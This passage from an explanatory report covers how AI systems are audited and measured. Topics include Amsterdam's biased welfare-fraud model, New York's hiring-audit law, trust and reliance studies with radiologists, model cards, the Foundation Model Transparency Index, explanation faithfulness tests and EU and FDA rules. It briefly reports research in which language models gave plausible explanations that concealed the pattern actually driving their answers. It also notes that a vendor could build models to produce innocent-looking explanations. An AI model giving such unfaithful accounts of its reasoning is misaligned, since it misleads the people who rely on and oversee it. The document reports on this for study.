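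The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationality as people with Western nationality. The caseworkers' process was also biased, but it wrongly selected women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

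To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the rest. The retrained model therefore associated non-Western nationality less strongly with a need for investigation. On the earlier applications, the gap in the false-positive share almost vanished. But the gap in the last measure grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

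From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation found something barely changed. The city shelved the project in late November 2023.

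Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were marked as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher threshold could have prevented the extra investigations, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction. The pilot lasted only three months, so chance may partly explain the change. The city had also completely replaced the caseworkers' process, so it had nothing to compare the model against. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have allowed a direct comparison on similar applicants.

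Critics doubt that the project should have gone ahead at all. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how Amsterdam followed the standard advice on responsible AI and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. The city's defence is that it treated the pilot as a test. In its algorithm register entry, it promised to decide afterwards whether the new way of working was better, and it did. Ending the pilot did not make the old process fair, because the city's own figures had shown that caseworkers were biased too.

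### Outcomes that nobody observes

Smart Check's training data had selective labels, meaning that the true outcome was known only for people whom an earlier decision had selected. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 100 in each group made a mistake. Caseworkers investigate 400 people from group A and 100 from group B, chosen at random, and find 40 mistakes in group A and 10 in group B. A developer who treats everyone else as correct will conclude that group A makes mistakes four times as often. Using only the investigated cases would correct this error in the example, but real caseworkers investigate people who look suspicious, so their cases differ from the general population.

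Selective labels also limit which fairness metrics an auditor can calculate once a system is running. If investigators check only flagged applications, the auditor can calculate the false-positive share and the share of flags that were wrong. The false-positive rate and equal opportunity also require the true outcomes of people the model did not flag. Whatever its drawbacks, the city's preferred measure has the practical advantage of not requiring those outcomes.

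The usual remedy is to investigate a random sample of unflagged cases. If 5 of 50 such cases contain mistakes, about 100 of every 1,000 unflagged cases probably do, but the sample is so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about 30 to 220. Random sampling also subjects people to an intrusive investigation when nobody suspects them of anything.

Face searches have the same problem. If an officer dismisses a candidate or drops an inquiry, the police may never find out whether the match was right. Employers rarely learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

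### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 avoids this problem by requiring a measure that can be calculated without data on outcomes. Since July 2023, employers in New York City that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, a form of the disparate impact ratio that divides the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group.

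The duties under New York City's AI hiring law, as listed in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), do not include reaching a minimum impact ratio. They cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that screened out older applicants could still have perfect impact ratios. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

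Few employers have published results. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits in the law's first six months. This count is weak evidence of how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer that publishes nothing may be breaking the law, have no such tool, or have decided that its tool is not covered. Another obstacle, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, is that many employers do not record applicants' race and gender.

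The city has done little to find out which explanation applies. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement of the law ineffective. DLA Piper reports that the responsible department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relies on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. According to the Comptroller's summary in 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Applicants to those employers are unlikely to complain, because they don't know that a tool screened them. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes, and a 2026 city law requires a study of how such tools affect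 employees.

### Small groups and control over access

NPL counts a system as equitable if the difference between groups is not statistically significant. Under this rule, a system can pass because the test was too small to detect a large difference. In NPL's test of the Cognitec algorithm at a threshold of 0.90, for example, the algorithm found 90.1% of the Black women who volunteered and 83.0% of the Black men, a gap of 7 points that fell just short of significance. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that a Cambridge University study found a live face-recognition system in Essex significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than others. NPL also found that the system identified Black men most often and white men least often, but judged the difference not significant. A police force could quote NPL's result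 as a pass, although both studies found a difference in the same direction. Auditors should report the size of a difference and its margin of error as well as the verdict.

The organisation under audit often decides what the auditor sees. Amsterdam answered a records request from Lighthouse Reports immediately, whereas requests elsewhere had taken more than a year. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran tests that the journalists had designed and gave them only the totals. The journalists saw no sign of tampering, but they could not have ruled it out, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Rotterdam and the French welfare agency told Lighthouse Reports that they had never tested their models for bias. Published audits may therefore come disproportionately from the organisations that took the most care.

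Organisations can also delay publication. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The police and crime commissioners who oversee local forces complained in a statement (APCC, 2025) that policing cannot "mark its own homework". By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces with their consent and made 107 recommendations (ICO, *Facial recognition in policing*).

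The British government plans a law that would require police forces to show independent evidence that their face-recognition systems are unbiased, and would let a regulator suspend the systems' use. Another test on a few hundred volunteers might meet that requirement unless the law also makes forces disclose their match thresholds and record what happens to the people their searches return.

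## Studies of how far people trust a model

The officers who arrested Alvi Choudhury were supposed to catch the face-search algorithm's mistakes. Whether people catch such mistakes depends partly on how much they trust the model, and testing the model alone can't measure that trust. In *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, Stanton and Jensen (2021) repeat an early argument that because some people used banking machines and others did not, even though the machines were the same, the difference had to lie in the people.

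People who trust a bad model will follow its mistakes, so more trust is not always better. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) calls trust calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. This calibration is separate from that of a model's confidence scores.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) also separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. A customer may distrust a bank's adviser but follow the advice because nothing better is available, or trust the adviser and still reject one recommendation. Researchers therefore measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching what people do.

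### Questionnaires

Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the best-known trust questionnaire in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 to 7. Seven statements express trust, for example that the system is reliable, and five express distrust, for example that it is deceptive. Researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12. Someone who answers 4 to everything then scores 4, and someone who reports strong trust and strong distrust by answering 7 to everything scores 4.5. Reporting trust and distrust separately would show the difference between these two people. It can be sensible to hold both attitudes, and Stanton and Jensen cite research on organisations in which healthy relationships often combine them, as in "trust but verify".

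Newer questionnaires can be shorter. Schemmer and colleagues used four statements, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." People's answers to the four were highly consistent with one another, but consistent answers may still predict behaviour poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

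### Agreement, switching and appropriate reliance

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two measures of behaviour. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the model's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the model's figure. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. With automated vehicles, researchers can also measure how long a driver takes to override a mistake.

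Agreement, switching and the weight of advice do not depend on whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues propose two ratios that do. Both require the person to answer before and after seeing the advice:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases the person corrected / cases where the person was first wrong and the model right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept the right answer / cases where the person was first right and the model wrong

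The ratios leave out cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person was relying on the model or on their own judgment.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans with the tumour classifier. At first, both are right about 65 scans and both are wrong about 5, and she leaves those answers alone. Only the classifier is right about 10 scans, and only the radiologist is right about 20. The hospital then adds persuasive explanations to the display and repeats the test on a similar set:

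| | Labels only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Her mistakes corrected, out of 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Her right answers kept, out of 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Agreement fraction | 80% | 88% |
| Switch fraction | 33% | 60% |
| RAIR | 60% | 80% |
| RSR | 80% | 50% |
| Final accuracy | 87% | 83% |

With the explanations, she agrees with the classifier more often but is less accurate than the 85% she achieves alone.

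The ratios are most useful together. If there are only two possible answers, someone who switches to the model's answer in a random 60% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 60% and an RSR of about 40%. The two add up to about 100% for anyone who switches without regard to whether the model is right, so the amount above 100% measures how well a person tells good advice from bad. In the example, this amount falls from 40 points to 30.

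Accuracy alone cannot measure this ability. If the classifier were right in most disagreements, the radiologist could become more accurate just by deferring to it more often.

A drawback of the ratios is that they require people to give a first answer before seeing the model's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which recorded a first answer. In a workplace, people often see the advice immediately, and they may treat it differently if they have not yet committed to an answer.

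### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the model's advice was right half the time. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most:

| | Advice only | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
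| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The highlights made people more willing to accept correct advice, although their reported trust hardly changed. Schemmer and colleagues infer from the RSR of 71.9% that people without highlights were good at recognising wrong advice. But these people also kept their own answer about 70% of the time when the advice was right. Their two ratios add to 101.5%, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. With highlights, the sum was modestly better, at 108.3%.

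Other explanations mostly changed how willing people were to follow any advice, right or wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at accepting right advice (higher RAIR) and worse at resisting wrong advice (lower RSR). In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images, and explanations shown with confidence scores had the opposite effect.

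Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether people would respond to a visible conflict inside a model. In their study, 240 people assessed used-car prices with a model that drew on photographs and technical specifications. Some also saw what the model concluded from each source separately. Participants followed the model's overall advice more when they could see that the two conclusions agreed, but seeing a conflict did not change their decisions. The researchers had ensured that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed, so ignoring a conflict did no harm. The results are therefore better evidence that visible agreement can be misleadingly persuasive than that ignoring a conflict is a mistake.

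Mishra and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses. In one, covering 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In the other, AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations made no further difference.

Raees and Papangelis found better results for cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, for example by having them decide first. This takes more effort, so busy staff may resist it. Raees and Papangelis also classify second opinions as helpful, and showing the AI's uncertainty as having no effect. However, Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on the AI whether or not the AI was right. Most participants in the 22 experiments were not experts, so the results are hard to apply to radiologists.

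### Experiments with doctors

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from GPT-4 in different formats:

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) | Share of wrong diagnoses followed |
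|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, which probably explains part of the gain. The reasoning had no significant advantage in cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. However, a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning.

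The radiologists rated the three formats as similarly helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in accuracy. GPT-4 was released in 2023, and the effects may differ with current models.

Training may not be enough to protect doctors from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and were free to consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into its advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the errors affected three of the six cases, and this group scored an average of 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the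 effect on those who did was probably larger than this gap.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

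Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so the differences in their results combine the harm from wrong advice with any benefit from right advice. Comparing wrong advice with unaided work isolates the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports such a comparison from a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the professionals' baseline.

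Doctors can also benefit too little from a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who used the model may have rejected its correct answers or asked it poor questions, but the scores do not show which.

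The benefit of a model's advice may depend on the user's expertise. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, the models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased answers greatly reduced the gain.

### NIST's formula and the Pentagon's trust centre

Stanton and Jensen wrote their paper as a draft report for NIST, numbered NISTIR 8332. It proposes a formula for the trust that a user places in a system for a particular task:

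trust = user's general readiness to trust AI × user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness

To calculate perceived technical trustworthiness, the user considers nine characteristics, including accuracy, safety, privacy and explainability. Each has a weight for how much it matters in the task, and the weights add up to 1. The user multiplies each weight by the characteristic's sufficiency, which is its measured value divided by the perceived risk, and adds the results. In one example, a critical-care doctor rates the importance of safety as 10 out of 10 and that of privacy as 2.

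The formula helps explain why trust can be misplaced. If a better interface raises the user-experience score from 0.6 to 0.9, trust rises by half, even though the model is no better. But the formula is not ready for use as a measure. An accuracy of 0.9 and a risk of 0.5 would give a sufficiency of 1.8, so trust could exceed 1, although Stanton and Jensen intend it to lie between 0 and 1. They call the formula illustrative and leave open how to rate risk. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023 but says the work provided a foundation for its newer research on measuring user trust.

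In 2023, the Software Engineering Institute and the Pentagon's research and engineering office launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, there were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI, and the centre would develop them for military use. Its guidebook, dated 11 April 2025 (*CaTE guidebook publication details and scope*, 2026), makes recommendations for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It covers both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust.

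The centre also does field research. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* describes how Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected measures of trust from more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, mock combat and simulations. They created a questionnaire for AI-enabled weapons, and used information from a live exercise to build a virtual experiment with the same terrain and controls, so that a situation can be repeated under controlled conditions. The abstract gives no results, so it is not evidence that soldiers' trust matched the systems' performance.

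### Trust scores without users

Some developers use "trust score" for a number that estimates whether a model's prediction is correct, not how far people trust the model. Heinrich Jiang, Been Kim and colleagues proposed one in 2018. Their score is the distance from an input to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the predicted class. If the classifier labels a scan "tumour", and the scan is 2 units from the tumour examples and 6 from the healthy ones, the score is 3. Testers evaluate the method by checking whether correct predictions get higher scores than wrong ones.

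Other methods use information about people as well. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) tests an indicator meant to show people when to trust an AI's advice. For one set of medical decisions, its inputs include the AI's confidence and the doctor's confidence and expertise. The tests use data from earlier experiments, so they cannot show whether doctors would follow the indicator. *CRiDiT* (2026) argues that evaluations of trust must also account for the risk in a situation and for how trust changes during use.

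A hospital could display such a score beside each flag, but it would still need to test whether seeing it leads radiologists to accept more of the classifier's correct advice and reject more of its mistakes.

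## Transparency in documents and explanations

A radiologist deciding how far to rely on the tumour classifier can read documents to learn how its developer built and tested it, and use explanation methods to try to find out why it flagged a particular scan.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The dataset's creators use it to answer a standard list of questions, such as why the data were collected, who labelled them and which uses they do not suit. A hospital could learn from a datasheet for the tumour scans whether they all came from one make of scanner.

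A model card serves the same purpose for a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who introduced the idea soon afterwards, ask for the model's intended use, its training and test data, the metrics and the known limitations. They also ask for separate results for each group and condition. A card for the tumour classifier should therefore give the share of tumours it misses in women and in men, and on each type of scanner, instead of a single accuracy figure.

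A system card also covers the product around the model. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 describes risks that testers found and steps the company took before release. For the hospital, a system card might state the threshold at which the classifier flags a scan and what the radiologist sees on screen. Companies use these names loosely, and some "system cards" are mostly about a model.

Developers decide what goes into all of these documents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that model cards and technical reports generally lack essential information about the model itself. Six of the 13 companies studied, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on a group of four indicators covering details such as a model's size, architecture and origins.

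### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to many uses. The Index scores the companies that make such models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterward.

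For the 2025 edition, the Index team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, and the team compiled reports on six others from public information. Two scorers judged each indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the exercise.

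| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM had the highest score in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest, 14. The average fell sharply, but the test also became harder and the set of companies changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team tightened several others. For example, a company can no longer earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as "text generation".

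Part of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies willing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Among the nine companies in both editions, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while IBM's and Writer's rose.

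Training data is one of the weakest areas. Eight companies disclosed nothing about the size, languages or subject matter of their data, and gave outsiders no way to inspect or reproduce it. Releasing a model's weights does not solve this. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

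Companies are more willing to publish test results, but outsiders often can't check them. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how many of the test questions were also in the training data. Without that information, a buyer can't tell how much of a model's score comes from memorisation. A model that has memorised 30% of the questions and can answer 60% of the rest scores 72%, but it would score only 60% on new questions. Only four companies published risk evaluations when they released their models, and three published evidence that their safeguards worked.

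A high score doesn't show that a company's disclosures are true. IBM earned a point for stating that its model cost about $10 million to build. Wan and colleagues note that outsiders would find such costs very difficult to estimate, so a wrong figure might have earned the same point. A company can also earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

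A high score also does not show that a model is good. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that a model can perform well when its developer is opaque, and poorly when its developer is transparent. A company that publishes an alarming risk evaluation gets the same point as one that publishes a reassuring result. This is sensible, because otherwise the Index would reward companies for hiding bad news. But because all indicators have equal weight, an organisation chart counts as much as a risk evaluation. A hospital would learn more from the individual indicators than from the total.

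### Explaining a single output

Most explanation methods are forms of feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to the output. On a scan, these numbers usually appear as a coloured map. Common methods include:

- **Gradients**, which indicate how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each feature.
- **Occlusion**, which removes one feature at a time and records how much the output changes.
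- **Shapley values**, the basis of the popular method SHAP, which add the features in every possible order and average the difference that each one makes.
- **Integrated gradients**, which start from a blank input, restore all the features gradually and add up the gradients along the way.
- **LIME**, which runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple formula to the results.

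These methods can give different answers about the same output. Suppose a very simple tumour classifier looks for a dark centre (a), a ragged edge (b) and a swollen lymph node (c). Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the score is

0.6 × min(1, a + b) + 0.2 × c

Either a dark centre or a ragged edge is enough to add 0.6, and having both adds nothing more. A scan with all three features scores 0.8. The methods explain that score as follows:

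| Method | Dark centre | Ragged edge | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The first two methods rank the lymph node as the most important feature, and the others rank it as the least important. None of these rankings is wrong. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one feature, and here the other feature would make up for its absence. Shapley values divide the credit for the whole score, so the two features share the 0.6.

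In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often disagree about which features matter most to real models, and that data scientists tend to settle these disagreements by rules of thumb. A vendor could choose the method whose explanation looks best, and a dishonest vendor could build a model to produce innocent-looking explanations. A hospital should at least ask which method produced an explanation and whether the vendor chose that method before seeing the results.

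### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model used. A map that highlights the tumour may convince a radiologist even if the classifier relied on something else, so the radiologist's approval is weak evidence of faithfulness. The usual test is deletion, in which the tester removes features one at a time, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and reruns the model after each removal. If the explanation is faithful, the model's score should drop early.

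In the example, the Shapley values put the dark centre and ragged edge first, while the gradient puts the lymph node first:

| Features removed | Score, Shapley order | Score, gradient order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The Shapley values do better because their average is lower. A random order would also average 0.40, so by this measure the gradient's ranking is no better than chance. But a tester who removed only one feature would have reached the opposite conclusion. A report of a deletion test should therefore include the whole curve and the result for a random order.

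Removing a feature from a real image is harder, because the tester has to put something in its place. A black square over part of a scan creates an image unlike any in the training data, and the classifier's score may change for that reason alone. Sara Hooker and colleagues dealt with this in 2019 by also removing the pixels that explanation methods rated as important from the training images, then retraining the model. Several popular methods were no better than choosing pixels at random. A drawback is that the retrained model is not the one the explanation was about.

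Julius Adebayo and colleagues used a simpler check in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and looked at whether the explanations changed. Some methods still produced nearly the same maps. Those maps mostly traced the edges in the image, so they could not have been explaining the model's decision. Failing this check is a good reason to reject a method, although passing it does not prove that the method is faithful.

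Language models can explain their answers in words, and testers can check these explanations by changing the input. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the answer options in a prompt's sample questions so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Two open-source Python libraries cover most of this work. Captum, which began at Facebook, calculates attributions for PyTorch models and offers a few measures of their quality. Quantus, by Anna Hedström and colleagues, concentrates on evaluation and has more than 30 metrics, including deletion tests, checks with random weights, and tests of whether an explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly. A team can produce attributions with Captum and test them with Quantus, but it still has to choose what replaces a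 deleted feature, and that choice can change which method scores best.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Developers have mostly published documents voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act makes documentation compulsory for high-risk systems. Three of its articles bear most directly on measurement:

| Article | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 11, technical documentation | Describe the system's design, data and testing before putting it on the market, and keep the description up to date |
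| 13, transparency | Give the organisation that will use the system instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an "appropriate" level of all three throughout the system's life, and state its accuracy and the metrics used |

The technical documentation is for regulators, so patients and journalists will not usually see it. Article 86 comes closer to explanation in the second sense. It gives people a right to learn what role a high-risk system played in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and the main elements of those decisions, but it doesn't require a feature attribution. The Act also uses "transparency" for the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, this duty became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

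Article 15 names several of the attacks in NIST's taxonomy, including poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. But it sets no minimum accuracy, perturbation budget or attack success rate. A single figure would make little sense for both a tumour classifier and a hiring tool. The Act instead tells the European Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods. Technical standards are meant to define how to meet the requirements in practice, according to the JRC, the Commission's research centre.

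The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, policing and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules would apply to Amsterdam's welfare model from the first date and to the tumour classifier from the second.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the rules will cover systems already in service on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though it is unclear how this applies to public authorities. A hospital could therefore install a classifier in July 2028 and use it for years without the developer having to meet Article 15, although the law on medical devices would still apply.

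### The unfinished standards

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a harmonised standard translates "legal requirements into technical specifications". Companies do not have to follow one, but they have a strong reason to, because once the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a system which conforms to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

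The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* reports that they missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the late standards among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

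By late October 2026, only one standard, EN 18286, had gained legal effect, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 14 October. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it sets requirements for a developer's quality management system. These concern how a company organises its work, and a company with excellent procedures could still produce a fragile classifier, so EN 18286 does not fill the gap in Article 15.

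Standards that might fill this gap are still drafts. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, covers poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. It went out for public comment in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Progress on robustness is harder to follow. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, gives the title of prEN 18229-2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary of the draft is about transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg, calls the same draft "Transparency" and lists no major European draft with "robustness" in the title.

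CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the work through an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote if the public consultation goes well (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They would then address comments from that consultation in the next version, so the first could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. CADE Project's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is also preparing guidelines in case the standards are not ready in time.

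Outsiders have struggled to find out who is writing the EU's standards for AI. In 2025, a complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the drafting committee and the minutes of one of its working groups. The European Ombudsman has since called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The affiliations matter because an expert who works for a developer may prefer a metric on which that developer's products do well.

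International standards are further along. The second part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks covers formal verification. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes its scope as how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness. How large a change a model must withstand is a separate decision, so one vendor could follow the standard and prove robustness to changes of 1 brightness step, while another proves it for 8. Portail Qualité also lists published international documents on transparency (ISO/IEC 12792) and explainability (ISO/IEC TS 6254). None of these creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard.

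### The FDA's guidance on medical devices

A regulator for one sector can be more specific because it knows what the product is for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before sale. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that developers describe their training and test data, report performance for relevant groups of patients and address threats such as poisoning and evasion. The draft also includes an example model card. The recommendations are not binding, but a developer that ignores them still has to convince the FDA that its device is safe and effective.

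The FDA has also addressed the problem that documents go out of date when a model changes. Under guidance from December 2024, a developer can submit a plan that describes future changes to a model, how the developer will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the tumour classifier's developer could get approval in advance to retrain it for a new scanner, provided the retrained version detects at least as many tumours as the original on a fixed set of test scans.

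## Trade-offs between properties and attacks on the metrics

After retraining to resist altered scans, the tumour classifier may detect as many tumours as before but make more of its errors on one group of patients, or leak more about the patients in its training data. Developers will miss these side effects if they test a defence only against the attack they built it for.

### Robust training and unequal errors

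Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, measured how adversarial training affects the gap between predictions for men and women. Their models used 45,222 census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, without sex as an input. The simulated attacker could change six numerical inputs, such as age and weekly working hours. The table gives average results from three runs of the simpler of their two models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. The selection gap is the share of men predicted to be high earners minus the share of women.

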